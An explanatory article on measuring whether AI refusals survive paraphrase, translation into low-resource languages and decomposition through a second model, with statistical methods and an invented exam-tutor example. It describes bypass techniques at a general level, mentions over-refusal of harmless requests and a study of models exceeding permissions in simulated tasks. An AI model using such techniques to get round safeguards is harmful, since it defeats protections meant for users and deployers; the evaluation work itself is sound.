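# Testing whether AI refusals survive rewording, translation and a second model

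## What these tests check

Companies train the AI language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline certain requests. Tests of refusal robustness check whether a refusal depends on what the user asked for or only on how the user phrased it. A tester takes a request that a model declines, changes its form without changing what it asks for, sends it again and compares the two responses. The original wording, usually in English, is called the canonical prompt, and each changed form is called a variant. A variant may be a rewording in the same language, a translation, or a version that has passed through a second AI model.

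### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, including knowledge its developer would not want it to share. The model learns to refuse in a later stage, when people or other AI models judge which of several responses is better and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. If the preferred response to a dangerous question is a polite refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that question and, the developer hopes, others like it.

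A response counts as a refusal whether it declines the request or avoids it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a maths tutor whose instructions forbid giving students the answer. When a student demands the full solution, the approved response is a friendly question about the first step.

Developers also put guard models around the main one. These separate classifiers screen the request, the response, or both. Developers may also monitor activity across an account. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for policy violations and, after human review, may refer the most serious cases to law enforcement. ConductAtlas's summary of the company's usage policies lists loss of access among the penalties for circumventing safeguards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety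 Report, shows the common picture of these layers as slices of Swiss cheese, in which every layer has holes and the next is meant to catch what gets through.

The layers make any test result harder to interpret. A tester who sees a refusal cannot always tell whether the model or a guard model produced it. Tests mostly fail to measure monitoring because, as *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out, evaluators typically look at one interaction at a time. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also explains that the Model Spec's rules cover the model, while monitoring and policy enforcement belong to the wider system that users deal with.

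Restricted content is whatever the model should withhold. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines restricted behaviours as those a model's safety training teaches it to avoid, such as aiding a crime or leaking personal details. OpenAI's rules use finer categories, reserving "prohibited" for sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce. "Restricted" covers sensitive personal data and information hazards, meaning detailed, actionable steps towards harm, and "sensitive" covers material such as gore that some contexts justify. The rules often allow only some content on a topic, so a model may give a general account of an illegal drug but not a recipe with quantities.

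Restrictions can also come from the business that deploys the model, as the maths tutor's did, so an example can be harmless. Suppose a school has told its tutoring assistant not to reveal the answer key to Friday's chemistry exam. A student sends the canonical prompt, "Give me the answer key for Friday's exam," and the assistant declines.

### Treating like requests alike

All the tests rest on the principle that a restriction should apply equally to requests for the same thing. An assistant that withholds an answer key from a student who writes in English should also withhold it from one who writes in Tamil. OpenAI's rules apply the same principle to responses. Under them, disallowed content in disguised form, including content in another language, counts as if the model had provided it directly.

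*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) turns the principle into a definition. It uses a rule *M* that pairs each request in one set with exactly one in another, such as each English request with its Tamil translation. Both requests in a pair must have the same core meaning and be equally harmful. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to either request in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. Formally, *S(x) = S(M(x))* for every pair, where *S(x)* is 1 if the response to request *x* is safe and 0 if it is not.

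This requires only that the assistant be consistent. An assistant that gave out the answer key in every language would pass, and so would one that refused every message, including harmless questions like "When is the exam?" A useful test must therefore also measure how often the canonical prompts get a safe response, and include harmless requests alongside the restricted ones.

Harmless requests matter because the principle can fail in two directions. The assistant may refuse the key in English but release it in Tamil. It may also tell an English-speaking student which chapters the exam covers but refuse the same question in Tamil, which protects nothing and leaves one student worse off. Evaluators call refusing a harmless request over-refusal. In an example from OpenAI, a traveller wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal locally, and refusing to translate the question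 violates the rules.

In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) gave OpenAI models the openings of sentences about women, men and people in general and collected the completions. In one GPT-5 condition, the model refused 11.52% of the prompts about women and 0.59% of those about men. This doesn't test rewording, because a sentence about women asks for something different from one about men, but it suggests that changing a single word can greatly affect whether a model refuses.

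### The three changes and their borders

Rewording keeps the language and changes the vocabulary or sentence structure. "What are the right answers to Friday's questions?" is a rewording of the student's request. Translation moves the request into another language. Code-switching, which mixes two languages within one sentence or request, falls between the two. For example, a student might write in English and put only the words "answer key" in Spanish. It makes sense to group code-switching with translation because it introduces a second language, but a good result on mixed sentences does not replace a result on fully translated ones. The language of the request may also differ from the language of the material it concerns. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) includes requests in six languages about documents in four, so a request in Romansh may be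 about a document in German.

In a second-model test, another AI system handles the request, or pieces of it, before the protected model responds, or handles the response afterwards. If the second model only rephrases the student's question once, the tutor receives an ordinary rewording, and the result belongs with the other rewordings. The case is different when the second model leaves out information. In decomposition, for example, it omits the overall goal and asks the protected model only for parts that each look harmless. No single message then matches the canonical prompt, so the tester has to compare the original request with the whole exchange.

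Better-known ways around a refusal include role-play, encoded text and machine-optimised strings. Role-play adds a character or story that gives the model a reason to comply. Wei and colleagues attribute such tricks to competing objectives, in which the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. Broomfield and colleagues exclude these tricks from their definition because they can greatly change what the request means. Machine-optimised strings are sequences of characters that a computer search has found to make a model more likely to comply. They often make no sense to a reader, and a user would not type one by accident.

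Encoded text, such as a message in cipher, is harder to separate from rewording and translation because it also preserves meaning. Broomfield and colleagues count ciphers as equivalent forms, and Wei and colleagues list synonyms, translation and ciphers together as kinds of obfuscation. The better reason to treat encoded text separately is that hardly anyone writes to a chemistry tutor in cipher, whereas everyone rephrases and Tamil speakers routinely write in Tamil. A weakness in handling translated or reworded requests can therefore appear in normal use, without an attacker.

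Some cases stay difficult even with these definitions:

- A student who already holds the answer key pastes it in and asks for a Polish version. This is a request *to translate*, which is different from a translated request. OpenAI's rules generally allow a model to translate restricted text that the user supplied, provided it adds nothing, on the grounds that the user has the content already. A tester who scored the Polish key as a leak would be counting permitted behaviour as a failure (unless the school's own instruction ruled it out).
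- A variant moves the request into the past tense. Broomfield and colleagues cite a change of tense among the alterations that leave meaning intact. Sometimes it does. But "What were the answers to last Friday's exam?" concerns an exam that the class has already sat, and the teacher may be glad to have the assistant go through it.
- A variant drops the user's stated purpose. Under OpenAI's rules a model should refuse a user who announces an illicit aim, even where it would give the same information to someone who had not. Two requests for identical facts can then rightly get different responses, and the tester has to decide whether the purpose was part of the request.

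### The word "laundering"

Papers on these changes often use "laundering", an informal term with no settled definition, by analogy with money laundering. Golchin and Wetter (2026) use it in *Intent Laundering* for rewording that removes alarming words from a request but keeps the intent. Russinovich and colleagues describe "capability laundering", in which a weaker model without safeguards gets help from a stronger, safeguarded model on harmless-looking pieces of a harmful task.

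Other papers use "laundering" in senses that have little to do with refusals. For Wyer and colleagues, harm laundering occurs when a safety measure appears to reduce a harm but actually turns it into a form that the measure's own metrics miss. *PADBen* (2025) uses "launder" for paraphrasing text to get it past AI-text detectors, and *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) is about restyling a model's training text. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, the word seems to mean reusing a document without crediting it.

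Another group of papers covers claims that gain credibility as they pass through a system. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes statements that acquire authority just because they passed through a tool or a second model. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) covers handovers between models in which a claim of authorisation is kept but the warning that nobody has verified it is lost. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) studies what happens to information about a text's origin when a coding agent summarises its own working notes.

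In most of these senses, a transformation removes the feature that a check relied on. This similarity is loose, and figures for one sense don't apply to the others. For example, *Compaction Laundering* reports rates of 67% to 69% for one coding tool with models from three developers, but those rates are for summaries.

### Why testers expected failures

Refusals can fail when a request is reworded or translated mainly because pretraining draws on a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, as Wei and colleagues explained in 2023. A model therefore acquires abilities that its safety training never covered. In what they called mismatched generalization, the model can follow a request in an unfamiliar form, but its refusals do not extend to that form. They doubted that building larger models would fix this, since a larger model can do more and safety training then has more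 to cover. The argument also applies to guard models. An English-only classifier is of little use against a Tamil request that the main model can easily follow, and Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The mismatch is easiest to see in languages. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training. Broomfield and colleagues chose Welsh and Tamil for their tests because Welsh makes up only 0.012% and Tamil 0.047% of a 2024 release of Common Crawl, a web archive widely used for pretraining. English makes up 43.42%, about 3,600 times the Welsh share. Models can often work in low-resource languages anyway, so if their safety training was mostly in English, they may answer a harmful request in one of these languages that they would refuse in English.

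Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's safety training covered languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide language support, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) in several languages. Developers may do work they don't report, so five is a minimum. Published research also concentrates on English. The review collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and discarded the 28% that weren't about language-model safety. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. The review also cites several studies, from 2023 onwards, in which commercial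 models behaved less safely outside English.

There is no comparable count for phrasing, since nobody can list all the ways of asking for an answer key. The expectation rests on the general argument, restated in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it. OpenAI concedes much of this, writing that training can never cover every possible behaviour and that what a model learns may generalise in ways the company did not intend.

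Still, the gap is a tendency, and some training does carry over. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports on models that could profit in simulated tasks by exceeding their permissions. Safety training reduced these violations on 24 new tasks, even when the permission rule was reworded without changing its meaning. A refusal test, however, rewords the user's request rather than the rule.

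## How to measure whether a refusal survives

To measure whether a refusal survives, testers use a paired test. They submit each request in its standard form and again as a variant, and a judge (a person or another language model) labels both responses. The judge labels a refusal as safe and any response that gives usable restricted content as unsafe compliance, even if it includes warnings.

Only the form of the request should differ between the two runs. The model version, the developer's standing instructions, the limit on response length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, should stay the same. A tester who translated the requests and also raised the temperature could not tell which change made the model stop refusing.

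Pairing also means recording the result for each request as well as the two totals. If 20 requests get through in English and 20 in Tamil, the totals don't show whether they are the same 20 or an entirely different set.

### Five rates from one test

Return to the school that has told its tutoring assistant to withhold exam answers. All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester writes 200 requests for withheld answers and sends each one in English, in Tamil translation and as an English paraphrase. The tutor gives away the answer to 20 requests in canonical form, 30 in translation and 24 as paraphrases. Matching each English request with its translation gives this table:

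| | Safe in translation | Unsafe in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in canonical form | 165 | 15 |
| Unsafe in canonical form | 5 | 15 |

The 30 failures in Tamil include 15 new failures, which are requests that the tutor had refused in English. There are also 5 recoveries, where the tutor gave the answer in English but withheld it in Tamil. The paraphrases produce 10 new failures and 6 recoveries. Four requests are new failures in both variants, so the two variants together expose 15 + 10 − 4 = 21 requests that looked safe in canonical form.

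Five rates follow from these counts. Let *N* be the number of requests, *C* the number unsafe in canonical form and *U* the number unsafe in a given form. Of the requests that are safe in canonical form, let *B* be the number unsafe in one particular variant and *E* the number unsafe in at least one variant.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | *U / N* | How often does the model give restricted content when asked in this form? | Canonical 10%, translation 15%, paraphrase 12% |
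| Conditional bypass rate | *B / (N − C)* | How often does this variant break a refusal that held in canonical form? | Translation 15/180 = 8.3%, paraphrase 10/180 = 5.6% |
| New exposure | *E / N* | How much did testing only the canonical form miss? | 21/200 = 10.5% |
| Union rate | *(C + E) / N* | What share of requests get through in at least one form? | 41/200 = 20.5% |
| Worst single form | largest *U / N* | How bad is the most dangerous form by itself? | Translation, 15% |

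The term "attack success rate" comes from security research, but the rate also covers people who aren't attacking the model, such as a student writing in Tamil. A change in this rate is a net figure. The rise from 10% to 15% combines 15 new failures with 5 recoveries, and a variant with 50 of each would show no change.

The conditional bypass rate covers only the requests a model originally refused, so its denominator depends on the model. A model that refuses nearly everything in English is scored on nearly all the requests, while a weaker model is scored on only the few it refused. The ranking of models can therefore change depending on which requests are counted.

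New exposure is a share of all 200 requests, so adding it to the canonical rate gives the union rate (10% + 10.5% = 20.5%). The same 21 failures are 11.7% of the 180 requests that were safe in English.

The union rate is 5.5 points higher than the rate for the worst single form because different requests fail in different forms. If the school fixed only the Tamil failures, 30 of the 41 exposed requests would still get through in English, 20 in canonical form and another 10 as paraphrases.

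### Telling a real change from chance

A rise from 20 failures to 30 could be luck. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 20 requests whose label changed, not the 180 whose label stayed the same. If translation made no difference, a changed label would be equally likely to go either way. The observed split was 15 to 5, and 20 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 4.1% of the time. This is the *p*-value, and because it is below the customary 5%, most researchers would call the result statistically significant. For the paraphrases the split is 10 to 6, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

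This calculation is the exact form of the test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on how many refusals can actually be attributed to a guardrail, also uses it. The test suits the individual variants but not the union. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* that the union already contains every canonical failure, so it can never show a recovery. In the tutor example, the union's split would be 21 to 0 by construction.

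A confidence interval adds the size of the effect and how uncertain it is. Pairing the results makes this interval narrower. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that some questions are hard for every model, so taking differences question by question removes variation that two separate averages would leave in. Miller compares two models, but the same reasoning applies to two forms of a request. In the tutor example, the paired 95% interval for the effect of translation runs from a rise of 0.7 points to a rise of 9.3. If the tester treated the English and Tamil results as unrelated samples, the interval would run from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 11.5, and the tester could not rule out that translation helped.

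Single rates need intervals too. The canonical rate of 10% has a 95% interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%, and new exposure has one of about 7.0% to 15.5%. These are Wilson intervals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* prefers them because the usual textbook formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where refusal test results often fall. If the tutor had withheld all 200 answers, the textbook formula would give a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would reach 1.9%.

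#### Responses that are not independent

The tester now has 600 responses, but they aren't 600 independent observations, because a request that is easy to refuse in English will probably be easy to refuse in paraphrase. Miller shows how much this can matter with a maths test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the versions of the same question gave 1.62.

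The usual remedy is to keep the versions of a request together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions. Each round draws questions at random from the test set, each with all its paraphrases, and recalculates the result. Many rounds show how much the result varies. The same method gives an interval for quantities with no simple formula, such as the gap between the union rate and the worst single form.

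When a request is run several times in both Tamil and English, the third Tamil run doesn't correspond to any particular English run. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026), a study of a medical model, therefore takes the majority label from each set of three runs and pairs those labels.

#### Many comparisons

A tester who tries 20 variants that have no effect should still expect about one of them to pass the 5% threshold. Holm's correction sets a stricter threshold to account for this. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With two variants, the *p*-value for the tutor's translation result must be below 2.5%. It is 4.1%, so the result no longer counts as significant.

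The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing model evaluations. The library offers both corrections and applies them to every comparison the tester ran, including those the tester might be tempted to leave out. A tester can also begin with a single overall test. The MedGemma study first used Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to several forms at once, to check whether compliance differed across its six forms. It then compared each form with the baseline.

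#### Small tests

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. If translation really pushes three out of every four changed labels towards unsafe, a tester with 20 changed labels would get a significant result only about 62% of the time, even before any correction. At the same proportions, the tutor test would have given a split of 6 to 2 with 80 requests (*p* about 0.29) and 30 to 10 with 400 requests (*p* about 0.002).

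A test's ability to detect an effect depends on the number of changed labels, which can be small even in a fairly large test. Zhou and colleagues used 370 requests, but a typical comparison in their study had only 26 changed labels. They estimate that this gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least 78% of the changes go the same way. *evalci* cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets in language research are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant. Testers can calculate how large a test they need beforehand, and a null result means little without that calculation.

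### The noise floor

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. The noise floor is how often the safety label changes when the tester reruns an identical prompt.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tester resends the 200 English requests and 6 of the 180 that had been safe come back unsafe. Then about 6 of the 15 new failures in Tamil might have appeared without any translation. McNemar's test is reasonably robust to this noise, because random changes should go in both directions about equally. The conditional bypass rate, new exposure and union rate are not, because they count new failures without subtracting recoveries, so noise can only raise them. The fair comparison is with the canonical prompt rerun once per variant, which means two extra English runs for a test with one translation and one paraphrase.

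Measured noise floors differ widely. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four fairly small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next word, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label, depending on the model. At temperature 1, 12.6% to 23.6% did. The judge accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 changes at temperature 0. Larsen used three labels (refuse, partial and comply), so a move from a refusal to a heavily hedged partial answer counted as a change. A safe-or-unsafe label would probably have changed less often.

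Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, reran 370 canonical prompts five times at temperature 0 on two commercial models and found no new failures, although the wording of the responses often differed. Even a floor of 0 out of 370 has an interval that reaches 1%. Because results vary this much between studies, testers have to measure the floor themselves on the model and settings they are testing.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove most of the noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at temperature 0. A request might leak an exam answer 30% of the time at the tutor's normal temperature but never at temperature 0. The test would then record a perfect refusal, although students would still get the answer 30% of the time. Lowering the temperature can also make the overall score less precise, because it turns middling probabilities into all-or-nothing results.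 In Miller's worked example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread difficulty, the smallest achievable variance triples.

Running each form several times and averaging the results is safer. In another of Miller's examples, a second run cuts the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Larsen reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a single response agreed with the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

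### More variants, more attempts

Adding a variant to a test can never lower the union rate, because a request that has failed once stays in the union even if the model refuses every other form of it. How much the rate rises depends on how many failures overlap. If all 10 of the tutor's new failures in paraphrase had also been among the 15 in translation, the union rate would have been 17.5%, compared with 22.5% if none had.

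The union rate, the share of requests that get through under at least one variant, can rise sharply as variants are added. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 settings of one encoding attack on the small open model Mistral-7B. The average success rate was 16% and the best setting reached 81%, but all 100 requests got through under at least one setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting reached 17% and the union rate was 43%. These results are for encoded text and can't be used to estimate rates for translation into Tamil, for example. But the union rate is calculated the same way for translations, so it too means little unless the tester also gives the number of variants.

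Repeated attempts work in much the same way. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The chance rises because the student keeps asking, even though the tutor hasn't become any weaker.

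Nguyen and colleagues also tested Llama 2, an older open model, on 50 harmful requests in their original wording. None succeeded when the model gave one response to each. When it gave 100 responses to each, an AI judge scored at least one response as a success for half of the requests, or 42% according to a rough manual check. The model is small and dates from 2023, and nobody had validated the judge for this test, so the exact figures deserve caution. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute a variant's success to the change in wording, since the original might also have succeeded after enough tries.

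Raising the sampling temperature makes it more likely that at least one of many attempts will succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 49 responses per prompt under each of many sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 climbed as the temperature rose. Some prompts became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, but more of them went from practically no chance of success per attempt to a small chance, which becomes large over 49 attempts.

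#### Why budgets must match

Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an attack success rate usually counts successful requests rather than successful attempts. If a tester sends a request 50 times and gets through once, the request counts as a success. Two papers can therefore use the same name for very different quantities. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one method had a success rate of 89% and a rival had 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. They liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

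An attack can also look more effective than it is when the baseline gets fewer attempts. Another study compared 17 attack methods, each with about 50 attempts, to unchanged requests with one attempt each. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unchanged requests 50 attempts at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded on Llama 2. In the original study, the best attack reached 88% on that model, and most of the others reached less than 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the attacks' apparent benefit may have come from the extra attempts.

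Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting method beat a fictional-scenario method by 64% to 32% under the original rules. When they allowed each method at most five responses per request, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting method also went from five separate searches to one, so the cap alone may not explain the reversal.

A tester can easily make the same mistake with the tutor by trying ten paraphrases of each request but only one translation, and counting any leak as a failure. The tester will then probably conclude that paraphrasing is the greater danger. Every form, including the canonical one, should get the same number of attempts. It is better still to plot how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, because readers can then compare tests at any number of attempts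 the tests have in common.

### Average or worst case

After testing several forms of a request, researchers have to decide which number represents the model. This problem first came up in ordinary capability tests. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, none of them about safety, with many paraphrases of each instruction. Tiny edits had large effects. For example, changing a comma to a colon in one rhyming task raised an older OpenAI model's accuracy from 8% to 85%. Paraphrasing also changed how the models ranked. In 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, at least one pair of paraphrases produced model rankings that disagreed more than they agreed.

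Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize a model's scores across different wordings of an instruction depends on the purpose. A company building one product can pick the instruction that works best and keep using it, so it needs the maximum score. A developer describing a model's general reliability should report the average. The two scores can differ widely. On the same rhyming task, two open models tied for the highest maximum score, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%.

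In a refusal test, the highest compliance rate is the worst result, and the user, who may be trying to get past the restriction, chooses the wording.

The argument for the average is that it describes ordinary use. Most students who ask for exam answers will ask once, in whatever words come to mind, and the school may want to know how many of those requests will succeed. The average also doesn't rise automatically when the tester adds variants. However, a plain average across forms treats them as equally common. The tutor's average over its three forms is 12.3%, but the expected rate would be 10.25% if 95% of students used the canonical English wording and 5% wrote in Tamil. Testers rarely have the usage figures needed to weight the forms.

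The argument for reporting the worst case is that a determined user needs only one form that works. Maple and colleagues accept this and want papers to keep reporting the best-performing attack. But they point out that even the worst single form understates the danger, because a user can switch forms between requests, so the union rate better measures what such a user could reach. To show how typical the worst form is, they also propose dividing the gap between the worst rate and the average by the worst rate. The result is 0.18 for the tutor and 0.80 for the 36 settings on Mistral-7B, where the headline rate of 81% was a poor guide to a typical setting.

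Worst-case figures depend on how hard the tester searched, so a more thorough tester can make the same model look worse. The highest of several noisy rates also tends to be too high, because chance helped make it the highest. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking a chosen instruction on fresh examples, and the same precaution would suit the variant that appears most dangerous. The union rate also assumes that a user can try every form of every request unnoticed, which is less plausible if the school checks its logs.

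Whether to focus on the average failure rate or the union rate, the share of requests that succeed in at least one form, should depend on how much damage a single failure does. If the tutor is only meant to stop students from skipping their homework, an occasional leak does little harm and the average is the sensible target. If it is guarding an exam key, one student who gets the key can send it to the whole class, so the school should care most about the union rate. Testers can let readers calculate both by publishing the label for every request in every form. The union rate can't be calculated from the rates for separate forms, since rates of 10%, 15% and 12% are compatible with any union rate from 15% to 37%.

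## Making sure the changed request still asks for the same thing

All of these rates assume that a variant asks for the same thing as its canonical prompt. If it doesn't, the pair no longer tests whether the refusal survives the change, and the label on the response is misleading whether the model refused or complied.

### How a faulty variant distorts the result

Rewording or translating a request can make it harmless. Suppose the Tamil translation of the student's request asks for the answers to a practice sheet, and the tutor shares them, as the school allows. A judge who only checks whether the tutor complied will record a bypass, although the tutor broke no rule. If the judge looks for Friday's answers instead, it will find none and record a safe response, even though the tutor never refused.

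A model tends to look safer when it can't understand a variant, because it replies with something irrelevant and a judge with only two labels must call that reply safe. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test requests in seven African languages, adds a third label, "deflected", for responses that neither comply nor openly refuse. Across 16 models, deflections rose from 6.1% of responses in English to 20.1% in the African languages, while refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%. The attack success rate rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, so a two-label test would have missed most of the change.

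Some of this deflection probably comes from poor comprehension, because it also rose on harmless requests, from 13% in English to 40% in Yoruba for GPT-4o. But the label also covers evasive responses, which other tests count as refusals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests even in English.

Native speakers had corrected the TukaBench translations, so most of the failures to understand probably came from the models. If a Tamil reader understands a request that the tutor doesn't, the failure points to a problem with the tutor. If the reader can't follow it either, the tester should throw the item out.

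Other tests have found much less incomprehension. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) checked whether xAI's Grok models only seemed safer in low-resource languages because they hadn't understood the requests. The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. The incomprehension rate was 2.2%, and correcting for it changed the attack success rate by less than 1%.

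The translation step sometimes returns text untranslated. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, found 274 items, 1.2% of those they audited, that were still in English after passing automatic format checks. Had they kept these items, each would have repeated the canonical prompt under a Turkish or Thai label, making the effect of translation look smaller than it is.

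A few bad items can change a conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a Tamil speaker reviews the tutor's 200 translations and rejects ten, all paired with English requests that the tutor had refused. Four are requests for the practice sheet, and the tutor's replies to them had counted as four of the 15 new failures. The other six are gibberish, and the tutor's irrelevant replies had counted as safe. Without the ten, the conditional bypass rate falls from 8.3% to 11/170, or 6.5%. The changed labels split 11 to 5 instead of 15 to 5, and the *p*-value rises from 4.1% to about 21%.

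### Producing the variants

Human translators can follow the intent of a request, but they are slow and may soften it. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test set for South Asian languages, therefore instructed its translators not to sanitise harmful intent and to flag any phrase they couldn't translate. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a test set in English and Korean, had native Korean speakers translate the requests and barred them from using AI tools to write or evaluate prompts.

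Machine translation followed by native review is cheaper. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers ran 440 harmful requests through Google Translate, and a native speaker of each language read all 440 and rewrote the inaccurate translations. They didn't use language models to translate because the models had often refused such requests in early trials. Akinode and colleagues used a similar process and paid 50 cents per prompt. Each correction took an annotator about four to six minutes.

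Zhou and colleagues used back-translation to paraphrase each English request, translating it into a very different language and then back. This kind of translation software has no safety filter, so it doesn't skip the worst requests, but the tester has little control over the wording it produces. Three of the four variants in the study also relied on the same Chinese translation software. The researchers acknowledge that this partly explains why the same requests tended to fail in several forms.

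A language model can do rewriting that translation software can't, such as turning a command into an indirect question. Zhou and colleagues used one only for that variant, while Al Sahili and colleagues used language models throughout to put seven English test sets into 11 languages. GPT-5.4 Thinking proposed three sets of translation instructions, which stressed format, the meaning of the test item or fluent wording. The researchers tried each set with five other models on 70 Thai items, producing 1,050 translations. They chose GPT-5-mini with the instructions that stressed meaning, which gave 68 well-formed translations out of 70. With the same instructions, all 70 of GPT-5.1's translations were well-formed, but the researchers projected that it would cost about $145 for the whole collection, against $97 for GPT-5-mini. The automatic checks for well-formed translations covered things like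 missing fields and refusals, and couldn't establish whether the meaning had survived.

In the two test sets where repairs were tracked, 978 of 6,820 translations (about 14%) failed these checks. Repeated attempts reduced the failures to four. Testers who drop the failures instead of repairing them risk biasing the test toward milder requests, because some failures in the Thai trial were refusals to translate, and models are presumably most likely to refuse the most alarming requests.

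### Sending every model the same text

Some testers avoid this work by asking the tested model to translate or rephrase the request before responding. Zhou and colleagues object that this confuses safety with skill at rewriting. If a tester tells the tutor to translate a request into Tamil and then respond, and gets no exam answers, the tutor may have refused the request, refused to translate it or written bad Tamil. A model with poor Tamil could look like the safest one. Each model would also respond to its own version of the request, so the tester couldn't compare their scores. Testers can avoid both problems by writing the variants in advance and sending the same ones to every model.

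A fixed text can still favour some models over others. For one part of TukaBench, the researchers discarded requests that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, which makes GPT-5.2 in particular look worse on the remaining requests. Testers refined the ROK-FORTRESS prompts by repeatedly trying them on American models, and Lee and colleagues warn readers to consider this when comparing Korean models with the rest.

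Fixed variants also can't reproduce how a user changes approach after a refusal. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), native speakers corrected a machine-translated opening prompt, then continued the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to each model's replies. This is closer to real use, but the results also depend on the speakers' persistence and ingenuity, not just the quality of the translation, and the models no longer receive the same text after the opening prompt.

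### Checking that the meaning survived

Zhou and colleagues accepted a back-translated paraphrase only if its surface similarity to the original fell within a set range, which excluded both near-copies and sentences that differed too much. However, surface similarity is a poor measure of meaning. "Give me the answer key" and "Don't give me the answer key" share almost all their words but make opposite requests.

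Translations share few words with the original, so testers compare embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They also use models trained to predict how good a translation is. Al Sahili and colleagues did both. Their average quality score was 0.84, but they advise against comparing scores between languages because the scale isn't the same for each. An average can also hide a few severe mistranslations that affect the results. For each request in each language, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder it was for models to handle safely than expected from its difficulty in English and the general effect of the language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this gap, but a few severe mistranslations produced some of its most extreme values.

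Back-translation also lets a tester who reads no Tamil check the Tamil version by turning it back into English and comparing it with the original. The second translation adds its own errors, so a good variant may look bad. Reviewers for *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* examined 100 back-translations per language and found accuracy above 90% for most languages, but lower for Tagalog and Irish. A bad variant may also look good, which is harder to notice. If the software translates "answer key" with the Tamil word for a door key, the back-translation may still read "answer key", although the Tamil version would have puzzled a Tamil reader.

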